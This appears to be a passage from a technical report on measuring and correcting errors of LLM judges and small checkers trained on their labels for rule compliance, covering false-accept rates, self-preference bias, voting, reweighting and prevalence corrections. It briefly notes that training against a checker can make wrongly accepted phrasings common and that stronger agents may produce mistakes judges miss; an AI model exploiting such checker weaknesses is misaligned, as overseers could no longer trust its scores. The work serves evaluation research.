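F1 mixes false accepts with false rejects, but the 74.6% figure makes it possible to separate them approximately. Let A be the share of all verdicts that correctly accept, R the share that correctly reject, and E the share that are wrong. For Gemini-3-Pro:

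1. The F1 for "followed" is 2A/(2A + E) = 0.909, so A = 4.99E.
2. The F1 for "violated" is 2R/(2R + E) = 0.681, so R = 1.07E.
3. The three shares add up to 1, so E = 1/7.06 = 0.142, A = 0.707 and R = 0.151.
4. Followed constraints make up 0.746 of the total, so the FRR is 1 − 0.707/0.746, or about 5%.
5. Violated constraints make up the other 0.254, so the FAR is 1 − 0.151/0.254, or about 40%.

The same steps give the other rows below. All the rates are rough because Wen's team calculated F1 for each example and then averaged the scores, while the derivation treats the verdicts as one pool.

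| Judge | F1, followed | F1, violated | Derived FAR | Derived FRR | Derived J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 32% | 5% | 0.63 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 40% | 5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 46% | 8% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 63% | 4% | 0.33 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 64% | 7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 83% | 7% | 0.10 |

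The judges differ much more in FAR than in FRR. QwQ-32B, which wrote the training labels for VerIF's checker, passes about twice as many violations as people do. But even people pass about a third of the violations, which suggests that many constraints leave room for disagreement. A company that revises its rule until careful readers agree on it should get better labels.

Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, which have fairly explicit standards. They did worst on style and on "situation" constraints, the benchmark's term for playing a role or staying within a described scenario. These two types also showed the widest gap between models and people. Constraints that apply in sequence or only under a condition were harder than simple ones, and responses from stronger generators were harder to judge. A labeller's error rate measured on a weak generator's text may therefore underestimate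 its error rate on a strong generator's text.

In the refund example, a company would normally put "promise no refund" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any customer writes. When Wen and colleagues asked judges which of two responses was better overall, the judges tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On one set of conflicts between user and system prompt, most judges ranked responses worse than chance. Strong judges did about equally well on all types of instruction when they had an explicit list of constraints, so the labelling prompt should ask whether a reply breaks the rule, not which reply is better.

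### Whether newer judges do better

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as judges on 653 constraints that people had labelled "yes", "partial" or "no". Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but a program that always answered "yes" would reach 85.0%, because 555 of the labels are "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning detected the rarer labels better overall, but its accuracy was 82.8%. Most judges called partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". Under a yes-or-no rule, these "yes" answers would usually be false accepts. For example, a reply that promises half the money back still breaks a rule against promising refunds.

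*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 305 pairs of a constraint and a passage from a longer document. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B, passed 45 of the 78 violations and rejected 6 of the 227 passages that satisfied their constraint. When it saw the original request and the whole document instead of the relevant passage, it passed 68 of the 78 violations. Showing the judge only the relevant passage is therefore an easy way to improve labels when a constraint governs only one part of a long text. The team chose the sample partly by the verdicts of an earlier judge, Qwen2.5-32B, so these shares don't estimate error rates on ordinary output. That judge was too strict rather than too lenient, and rejected 96 of the 227 satisfying passages.

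Judges can also detect a violation but understate it. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a judge that could mark unmet constraints as "stretched" or "violated" chose "stretched" for 450 of 470. People judging a sample of the same kind of output chose "violated" for 59 of 106. A labelling prompt with a middle category needs a rule for converting it to yes or no, and counting "stretched" as a pass would turn most of these failures into false accepts.

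*SEQUOR* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. All four of its judges were better at detecting violations than at confirming that a response satisfied its constraint. But the violating answers came from models instructed to violate the constraint, so the violations were probably blatant. The result is weak evidence about the subtle violations a generator produces while trying to comply, and a developer who tests a labeller only on instructed violations will probably underestimate its FAR.

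The studies use different texts, so they can't show how fast judges are improving. Their judges are also older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer of these errors.

### When the checker averages errors out and when it copies them

A label error is random if the stronger model makes it on some texts of a given kind but not others, with no pattern to which ones. It is systematic if the model makes it on most or all texts of that kind. The distinction matters because the classifier learns the most common label among similar texts.

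Suppose the training data contains 200 replies stating that "approved refunds arrive within five days", and all of them satisfy the constraint. If the stronger model mislabels 20% of them at random, cross-entropy is lowest when the checker gives such replies a 0.8 probability of satisfying the constraint. With a threshold of 0.5, it then accepts all 200, including the 40 that were mislabeled. If the stronger model mislabels 70%, the checker learns a probability of 0.3 and rejects all 200, including the 60 that were labeled correctly. In both cases, the checker gives every reply of this kind the label that most of them had in training.

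This averaging needs enough similar examples, and it fails if the checker trains so long that it memorises individual labels. Its benefit also depends on how developers use the score. A threshold of 0.9 would reject all 200 replies even in the first case, and a reward equal to the probability would be 0.8 when it should be close to 1.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, tested how different patterns of label error affect the encoder BERT. They trained it to choose which of nine relations a sentence expresses, with half of the training labels wrong. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other eight classes, BERT still reached 65% accuracy on correctly labelled test sentences, well above the 50% accuracy of its training labels. When each class's errors all went to a single other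 class, it reached only 41%. Evenly spread errors leave the correct label by far the most common one for each kind of sentence, whereas concentrated errors make one wrong label just as common as the correct one.

Language models' own errors fell between these patterns. Their mistakes followed relations between the classes, and three models confused similar pairs of classes. BERT reached 60.3% when trained on labels from Llama-3.1-70B, whose own accuracy was 52.7%. With labels from the larger Llama-3.1-405B, it scored 54.8%, slightly below the labeller's 55.2%. A yes-or-no constraint has only one wrong label, so errors can't spread over several classes, and averaging them out works only for kinds of text that the stronger model labels correctly more than half the time. On the one two-class task, detecting numerical claims in financial text, Llama-3-70B was right 89.9% of the time and BERT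 90.5%, so training removed very few of the errors.

### An early test on fourteen tasks

*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, by Pangakis and Wolken (2024), gives the clearest example of a student copying its labeller. They took 14 yes-or-no tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a speech in Congress concerns immigration. For each task, they trained small classifiers on 1,000 labels from GPT-4 or 1,000 from people, then tested them on 1,000 other texts with human labels. Most tasks involve detecting a feature in a text, so recall is the share of texts with the feature that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right. The table gives medians across the tasks.

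| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | 80% | 51% | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4's labels | 74% | 50% | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on people's labels | 54% | 71% | 0.62 |

BERT models trained on GPT-4's labels and on human labels have close F1 scores, so the authors call the two kinds of label comparable, but the errors are very different. GPT-4 answers "yes" too often, and the model trained on its labels does the same, while the one trained on human labels misses more texts and raises fewer false alarms. In the immigration task, GPT-4 at first answered "yes" for any speech that mentioned a foreign country, a rule that a classifier can easily learn from the labels.

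If the feature is a violation, saying "yes" too readily causes false rejects, whereas the judges in *IF-RewardBench* made mostly false accepts. A tendency for language models to say "yes" whatever the question would explain both results, though neither study tested this. A developer can check for it by asking "Does this reply promise a refund?" and "Does this reply satisfy the rule against promising refunds?" about the same few hundred replies. If the two sets of answers often conflict, the wording is affecting the labels.

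Pangakis and Wolken also tried removing doubtful labels. GPT-4 labelled each text three times with some randomness, and the three labels agreed on about 85% of texts. The consistent labels were much more accurate than the rest. Dropping the inconsistent ones left slightly more than 1,000 of the 1,250 training texts per task, but BERT's F1 fell by 0.004 on average. The smaller training set may have cancelled some of the benefit. But we would also expect little benefit if training averages out random errors, because the errors the filter removes are the more random ones, which BERT can already tolerate, and it keeps every error that GPT-4 makes consistently.

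### How the two models' error rates combine

A checker learns errors from the stronger model's labels and adds its own. Their combined effect is easy to calculate if the checker's verdict depends on the true label only through the stronger model's label. This means that among texts to which the stronger model gives the same label, the checker accepts those that meet the criterion and those that violate it at equal rates.

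Let u be the checker's acceptance rate for texts that the stronger model passes, and v its rate for texts that the stronger model fails. Then, for either true label,

P(checker accepts) = v + (u − v) · P(stronger model passes).

J is the difference between this rate for satisfying texts and for violating ones, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

J of the checker = (u − v) · J of the labels.

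Since u − v is the checker's J when the stronger model's labels serve as the truth, the two J values multiply.

Suppose the labels have an FAR of 40% and an FRR of 5%, close to the derived rates for Gemini-3-Pro, so their J is 0.55. Suppose also that the checker matches the labels 95% of the time on each class, which gives it a J of 0.90 against the labels. The checker accepts a violating text when it repeats a false accept or flips a correct rejection, so its true FAR is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41%. Its true FRR is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Its true J is therefore 1 − 0.41 − 0.095 = 0.495, which is the labels' J multiplied by the checker's J against the labels (0.55 × 0.90).

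If the independence assumption fails, J can be higher or lower than the value from the product rule. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 replies satisfy the constraint, and the stronger model passes 8,400 and fails 1,600. A checker that disagrees with 5% of the labels in each group would reject 420 of the passes and accept 80 of the fails. If every disagreement corrected a labelling error, the FAR would be 19%, the FRR 4% and J 0.77. If every disagreement introduced an error, J would be 0.46. The product rule gives a value near the bottom of this range because most of the labels are correct, so random disagreements mostly introduce errors.

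Choosing a checker by its agreement with the stronger model would favour the worse checker here. A perfect checker would agree with these labels on only 88% of the replies, because the other 12% are labelled wrongly. The flawed checker agrees on 95%, although only 84% of its verdicts are correct. High agreement on new texts means the checker can predict the stronger model's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If many of the labels are wrong, as here, most of the labelling errors must therefore be systematic.

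### Labellers that favour related models

Some systematic errors depend on which model wrote the text. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, cites earlier research in which judges rated their own outputs, and those of models from the same family, too favourably. One proposed explanation is that a judge prefers text to which it assigns a high probability, as it would to its own outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest that this bias may have helped Qwen3.5-4B as a judge in their benchmark, where the related Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote all the responses. The responses satisfied most of the constraints, so a lenient judge would score well.

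Training can lead a model to favour the outputs of another, otherwise unrelated model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) used three language models to write training data for smaller student models, then used the same three as judges. The judges tended to favour the students trained on data they had written. Developers often fine-tune a small generator on a larger model's outputs. If the larger model also labels the generator's texts to train the checker, its labels may be too lenient, and the checker may then learn to treat the generator's style as a sign that a text satisfies the constraint.

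Most of this evidence comes from overall quality scores and choices between two responses. The effect may be weaker for a narrow factual constraint, where style matters less. Developers can test for it by having people label some texts from each generator and comparing the stronger model's FAR across generators. They can reduce the risk by choosing a labeller from another model family that contributed no training data to the generator.

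### What each remedy can fix

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict removes only the errors that vary between runs. When Lee and colleagues repeated each judgement five times with randomness on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning changed its verdict on 5.2% of the constraints. It had got 17.2% wrong in a run without randomness, so most of its errors were probably stable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors within juries made up of a single model at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With a correlation of ρ, n votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 1.04 for five Qwen3 votes and 1.3 for five MiniMax votes. Because the checker already averages out random errors, a developer usually gains more by labelling new texts than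 by relabelling old ones.

Different models make more varied errors, partly because some are stricter than others. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges assessed the same assertions about answers. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. A majority vote limits the influence of the strictest and most lenient judges, but it can't show which level of strictness is right. Varying the prompts may also help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of judges were less biased when they differed in other settings as well as in the model.

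Majority voting does little to correct leniency that all the labellers share. If three labellers each have an FAR of 40% and make independent errors, at least two of them will pass a violating text 35% of the time. If one objection is enough to label a text "violates", the FAR falls to 6%, but the FRR rises from 5% for a single labeller to 14%. Correlated errors would make the improvement in FAR smaller. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that ordinary voting didn't solve the judges' tendency to miss invalid outputs, and that letting a minority veto the majority helped only partly. To find the most lenient judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses a small set with known answers to measure how often each judge affirms a wrong label. It then groups the five worst, whose agreement deserves less trust.

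Another approach lets the labelling model give several possible labels when it is uncertain. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, asked GPT-3.5 to list every label that might apply, then trained a small model on these lists, gradually giving more weight to the most plausible label in each. On a task that sorts questions into six types, GPT-3.5's single label was right for 71% of the training questions, while its list contained the right label for 89%. Using the lists raised the small model's accuracy on new questions from 81.0% to 87.8%. The gains on most of the other five tasks were smaller.

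This method loses most of its value when there are only two labels, as with a yes-or-no constraint, because a list with both labels rules nothing out. After the first step, the training target for such a text is the checker's own previous prediction, so the checker learns almost nothing from it. Listing both labels therefore amounts to abstaining, which is still useful if the developer sends those texts to a person. Dropping them would repeat the filtering that didn't help Pangakis and Wolken.

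People can correct systematic errors if they see the affected texts. Reviewing only the texts on which two labellers disagree saves time but misses the errors that both make. Suppose each labeller has an FAR of 40% and an FRR of 5%, and the reviewer is always right. If the labellers' errors are independent, both pass 16% of the violating texts, so the FAR after review is 16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the FAR after review is 33%, and they disagree on only about 520 of 10,000 replies. People should therefore also review a random sample of the texts on which the labellers agree. In *IF-RewardBench*, a third person checked about a third of the responses on which both annotators had agreed.

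Reviewing a sample of labels can also show how to clarify the prompt, which can correct the same mistake throughout the training set. Pangakis and Wolken compared GPT-4's labels with people's on 250 texts per task, read the roughly 50 texts where the labels differed, and revised the prompt. For the immigration task, they added that a foreign country counts only if the speaker mentions it in connection with American immigration. The average improvement across all tasks was small. They advise stopping after one or two rounds, since further changes may fit only the reviewed texts.

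Finally, developers can change the loss to allow for wrong labels. If the checker gives a text a probability f, then the probability that the stronger model labels it "satisfies" is

g = (1 − FRR) · f + FAR · (1 − f) = FAR + J · f,

where FAR, FRR and J describe the labels. Training applies cross-entropy to g instead of f. With an FAR of 40% and a J of 0.55, a kind of text that the stronger model passes 40% of the time gets f = 0, and one that it passes 95% of the time gets f = 1. The correction can work even when the labels pass most violations. With QwQ-32B's derived rates, violating texts would get a "satisfies" label 64% of the time and satisfying ones 93%. Ordinary training with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both kinds, while the corrected loss can still tell them apart.

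The correction works only if every violating text has the same chance of a wrong label. If the stronger model catches every direct promise and passes every indirect one, the indirect promises get the same label as satisfying texts, and the corrected checker will accept them too. The method of Ye and colleagues relaxes this assumption by using the labels of similar texts and a second model to infer the likely true label. It raised BERT's accuracy from 90.5% to 93.6% on the two-class task, and from 51.6% to 64.3% on the nine-class one with labels from Llama-3-70B. But similar texts help only if most of them have the right label, which isn't the case when the stronger model gets a whole group wrong. The simpler correction also needs the labels' true FAR and FRR, and estimating those takes texts that people have labelled.

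## Measuring whether the checker is valid

Two checkers can agree equally well with the stronger model's labels and still have very different false-accept rates, because those labels don't reliably identify the texts that violate the constraint. To measure false-accept and false-reject rates, developers need human labels on a representative sample of all the generator's output.

### Why held-out labels aren't enough

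A test on held-out labels from the stronger model measures how well the checker imitates that model. It does not measure validity, which is how well the checker's verdicts match the true labels. The test is still worth running, because low agreement with the stronger model shows that the fine-tuning failed.

Even when the labels are correct, a classifier can score well by relying on a shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two small models to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong, and tested them on groups of tasks that they hadn't trained on. It then altered the records of the attempts in a way that left the faulty step unchanged. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points from the same alteration. Every answer that became wrong moved to a later step, mostly towards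 the end of the record. The models had probably learned where errors usually occur rather than how to recognise them. Developers can run a similar test on a refund checker by adding a harmless closing sentence to each reply and counting the verdicts that change.

Shortcuts matter most when the texts differ from the training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges did very well on test sets resembling their training data but couldn't replace GPT-4 in general. Small models have improved a great deal since, but fine-tuning still can't cover every kind of text a checker will be used on.

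### Drawing the human-labelled sample

A validity test needs two people to judge each text independently. They see the written constraint and the input, but not the checker's verdict or the name of the generator. A third person settles disagreements.

People and checker must also apply the same rule. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested language models as judges of two customer-service agents. The reference score depended only on the final state of a database, while the judges also had to assess whether the agent had followed company policy. The policy forbade calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in every conversation. On retail tasks, Claude succeeded 9 points more often than GPT-4o by the reference score, but GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, rated Claude 17.8 points below GPT-4o. Almost a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for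 rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule, so at least part of the judge's apparent error arose because it and the reference score measured different things.

A simple random sample wastes most of the labels. In the running example, 500 random replies would contain only about 10 false accepts. Stratified sampling divides the replies into groups and draws a chosen number at random from each. The most useful groups combine the checker's verdict with the kind of output, such as the generator, the type of complaint or whether the reply mentions money. If each kind gets enough labels to estimate its own FAR, a phrase that the checker always accepts is much easier to find. Hand-picked hard cases also help find failures, but developers should keep them out of the estimated rates, because nobody knows how many other replies each one represents.

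Developers should report how often the two people agreed before any discussion. In one of Li's datasets, two experts judged 84 attempts by web agents and agreed on 89.3%. People's errors can easily outnumber those of a good checker. Suppose a perfect checker judges the 10,000 replies, and people wrongly mark 2% of the 8,000 satisfying ones as violations. The checker accepts these 160 replies, out of 2,160 marked as violations, so its measured FAR is 7.4% when its true FAR is zero.

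Every apparent false accept is therefore worth rereading. Li had GPT-5.5 review coding agents' patches (proposed changes to a program) that had failed their tests. GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted, but only 3% of those that all the judges had rejected. People should also reread some of the texts on which they and the checker agreed, because correcting only the disagreements makes the checker look better than it is.

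### Reweighting the sample

A stratified sample has a different mix of texts from the full set, so each label needs a weight equal to the number of replies in its group divided by the number that people labelled. Suppose people label 610 replies:

| Checker's verdict | All replies | Labelled replies | Weight | Satisfy | Violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 7,800 | 390 | 20 | 380 | 10 |
| Reject | 2,200 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 180 |

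The 10 accepted violations represent 200 replies and the 180 rejected ones represent 1,800, so the FAR is 200/2,000, or 10%. Without weights, it would be 10/190, or 5.3%. The FRR is 400/8,000, or 5%. Without weights, it would be 9.5%. With more groups, the calculation is the same, with one weight per group.

The FAR estimate is still rough because it depends on only 10 false accepts. The 95% interval for the share of violations among accepted replies is 1.4% to 4.7%, which puts the FAR between about 6% and 17%. Labelling more accepted replies would narrow this range much more than labelling more rejected ones.

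### What each metric hides

Several common metrics change with the base rate even when the checker doesn't. The table shows the running example's checker, with an FAR of 10% and an FRR of 5%, on two sets of replies.

| Metric | 80% of replies satisfy | 98% of replies satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 80% | 98% |
| F1 for "satisfies" | 0.96 | 0.97 |
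| F1 for "violates" | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Violations among accepted replies | 2.6% | 0.2% |

On the set with few violations, the checker catches nine violations in ten but is less accurate than a program that accepts everything. F1 depends on which class counts as positive, and it ignores correct verdicts on the other class. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each assigned verdicts at random at its own pass rate. Kappa suits comparisons between two annotators, but it falls when one class is rare.

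*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the choice of metric changes which judge looks better. The test set had 1,000 texts, 83 of them violations.

| Judge | FAR | FRR | Accuracy | F1 for "violates" | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 15% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| B | 43% | 8% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Accuracy, F1 and kappa are all higher for judge B (kappa is 0.42 against 0.38), although it misses almost twice as many violations. The team recommends balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so puts judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking a set of generators 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Larger test sets helped, but the benefit mostly levelled off beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

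AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen satisfying text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen violating one. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but it covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose a checker scores 5% of violations, all with the same phrasing, above every satisfying text and the other 95% below every satisfying text. Its AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that accepts even one satisfying text also accepts that 5% of violations, so the FAR is at least 5%. Developers who use a threshold should therefore report the FAR and FRR at that threshold.

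A checker is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that 90% of the replies scoring 0.9 satisfy the constraint. Calibration isn't enough either. If 80% of replies satisfy the constraint, a checker that scores every reply 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the replies that satisfy the constraint from those that don't.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

J treats a point of FAR and a point of FRR as equally bad, which suits comparisons between generators but often doesn't suit a filter. Suppose a promised refund costs the company $50 on average, and a wrongly rejected reply costs $2 of an employee's time. If a reply satisfies the constraint with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of 50(1 − p) dollars and rejecting it 2p. Accepting is cheaper when

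p > 50/(50 + 2) = 0.96.

In general, the threshold is the harm from a false accept divided by the combined harm from a false accept and a false reject. This works only if the scores are calibrated for the generator's actual base rate. Otherwise, developers can try a range of thresholds on the labelled sample, add up the errors at each one, weighted by harm, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

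At the running example's threshold, 200 false accepts and 400 false rejects cost $10,800. A stricter threshold with an FAR of 3% and an FRR of 15% would lower J from 0.85 to 0.82, but its 60 false accepts and 1,200 false rejects would cost only $5,400. Maximising J minimises the cost only when a false accept costs r/(1 − r) times as much as a false reject, where r is the base rate. Here r/(1 − r) is 4, but a false accept costs the company 25 times as much as a false reject.

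If the costs are hard to estimate, a company can set the highest FAR it will tolerate and choose the threshold with the lowest FRR within that limit. Either way, developers should choose the threshold on one set of labels and measure the error rates on another, as Collot and colleagues advise. The threshold that does best on one sample does so partly by chance, so its error rates are likely to be higher on new data.

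### Correcting the observed pass rate

Developers often want to know what share of a generator's output satisfies the constraint, for example to compare it with a new version. The checker's pass rate is a biased answer, because it includes false accepts and leaves out false rejects. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If r is the true rate and a the observed pass rate, the same reasoning as for the corrected loss gives

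a = FAR + J·r.

Solving for r gives

r = (a − FAR)/J.

In the running example, this is (0.78 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.80. The raw pass rate is too low when the true rate is above FAR/(FAR + FRR), here 67%, and too high when it is below that. It also shrinks differences between generators to J times their true size, so an improvement from 80% to 90% would appear as one from 78% to 86.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when J is zero, because it divides by J.

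### Confidence intervals and other estimators

The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the FAR and FRR are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this approximate variance:

Var(r) = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − r)²·FAR(1 − FAR)/mᵥ + r²·FRR(1 − FRR)/mₛ] / J²,

where n is the number of texts that only the checker judged, and mᵥ and mₛ are the numbers of violating and satisfying texts that people labelled. Suppose the checker judges 10,000 replies and people label 200 random others, of which 40 violate the constraint and 160 satisfy it. The three terms are 0.000017, 0.000090 and 0.000190. Dividing their sum by 0.85² gives a variance of 0.00041 and a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 80% ± 4 points.

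For small samples, the team's method adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each error rate, adjusts the pass rate similarly, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. It makes these changes because Rogan and Gladen's simpler interval is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. In simulations with an FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%, the new intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the two errors nearly cancelled.

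When the true rate moves by one point, the pass rate moves by only J points, so the correction divides by J to recover the true rate. This multiplies any error in the pass rate by 1/J and its variance by 1/J². A one-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1.2-point error in the corrected rate at a J of 0.85 and a 10-point error at a J of 0.10.

If the checker is weak, developers may get a better estimate by ignoring it and using only the human labels. The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that, when the FAR and FRR are equal, J must be above about 0.71 for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

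Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this correction with methods that use the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which the checker's verdicts exceed people's on the labelled texts. If the checker passes 156 of the 200 labelled replies and people pass 160, PPI adds two points to the 78% pass rate. A variant, PPI++, is

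r = H + λ(a − a_L),

where H is the share of labelled texts that people pass and a_L is the share of them that the checker passes. A λ of 0 uses only the human labels and a λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ chooses the value with the lowest variance.

Another method, based on the efficient influence function (EIF), replaces each verdict with the human pass rate among texts that got that verdict. This rate is 97.4% for accepted replies and 18.2% for rejected ones, and the average over all replies is again 80%. Maximum likelihood estimates the true rate, FAR and FRR together. For yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, these two methods and PPI++ are equally precise. The table applies the variance formulas to the running example, with 200 random labels.

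| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.0 points |
| PPI | ±3.5 points |
| PPI++, EIF or maximum likelihood | ±3.2 points |

The differences are much larger with a weak judge. On Chatbot Arena votes, where the judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, Chen and colleagues found that 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the three best methods.

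The more precise methods require labelled texts with the same base rate as the texts being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased when the base rates differ, while Rogan–Gladen remains valid as long as the FAR and FRR stay the same. Error rates measured on one generator's texts can therefore be reused for the next generator only if the checker has the same FAR and FRR on both.

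### When the generator changes

Suppose a new version of the generator satisfies the constraint only 60% of the time. If the checker's error rates stay the same, the pass rate is 61% and the correction returns 60%. But the new version may also violate the constraint in ways that are harder to detect. If the FAR rises to 30%, the pass rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69%. The old calibration then gives (0.69 − 0.10)/0.85, which is also about 69%, so it misses the entire error. In general, the corrected rate is wrong by

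[(1 − r)·(change in FAR) − r·(change in FRR)] / J,

where J comes from the old calibration. Here that is 0.4 × 0.20/0.85, or 9 points. Changes in the error rates therefore do the most damage when J is small.

Li's study suggests that such changes are common. Li tested three judges on patches from 35 versions of a coding agent, all of which tried to fix the same 250 software issues. The judges saw only the issue and the patch, while the projects' own tests decided whether the patch worked. The median FAR was 40% for GPT-6 Sol and about 66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. On the same issues, the judges' FAR was 21 to 26 points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the less successful half. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that greater ability causes the higher FAR, but more capable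 agents may make more convincing mistakes.

Li then took 20 pairs of successive versions and used the error rates from the old version to correct the new version's score. The correction raised the average error in the estimated improvement from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. The judges' median J was only 0.19 to 0.38 on these patches, so the correction would probably add less error with a better checker.

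Sharing one calibration between two models can reverse which one looks better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges assess the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the final answers removed. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

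Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with labels from both models got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. PPI++ has the same problem as Rogan–Gladen if the models share labels, because Fiedler proves that it then reduces to that method. He recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a strong warning against sharing, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost equal.

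Other simple checks can miss the problem. Some monitoring systems regularly rescore a fixed set of labelled texts, which can detect a change in a hosted judge but not a change in what the generator writes. A drop in the checker's accuracy from one task to another is a poor guide to whether its calibration will carry over. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on 1,176 transfers between tasks with 13 judges. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the failure of the old calibration was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for a second generator.

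The reliable approach is to label new texts from each version. Li recommends paired audits, in which people label the old and new versions' outputs for the same inputs. With 80 coding issues, the interval for the improvement was 14.9 points wide using only the reference labels. Adding the judge's verdicts with PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2 points, so the verdicts saved very little labelling.

### How many texts it takes to show that errors are rare

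A checker that accepts none of n violating texts may still have a false accept rate (FAR) above zero. It would reject all n with probability (1 − FAR)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on the FAR of about 3/n with 95% confidence, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. No false accepts among 30 violating texts therefore shows only that the FAR is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 violating texts, all of them rejected. If the checker accepts one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 4,700 texts.

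These numbers include only violating texts. If 20% of the generator's replies violate the constraint, people would have to read about 15,000 random replies to find 3,000 violations. If 1% do, they would have to read about 300,000. They would find violations faster by labelling only the replies that the checker rejects, but they would never find a false accept.

Developers can instead write violations or have a model write them, but the limit then applies only to violations of that kind. The limit also holds only if the texts are independent, so 3,000 variations on 50 phrases provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate replies. Training against the checker can turn a rare phrase that it wrongly accepts into a common one, so even a very low FAR on a fixed test set doesn't show that the checker is safe to use as a reward.

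### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Best-of-n selection and GRPO both compare outputs written for the same prompt, while most metrics combine outputs from many prompts. A checker can score well on those metrics just by recognising which prompts tend to produce violations.

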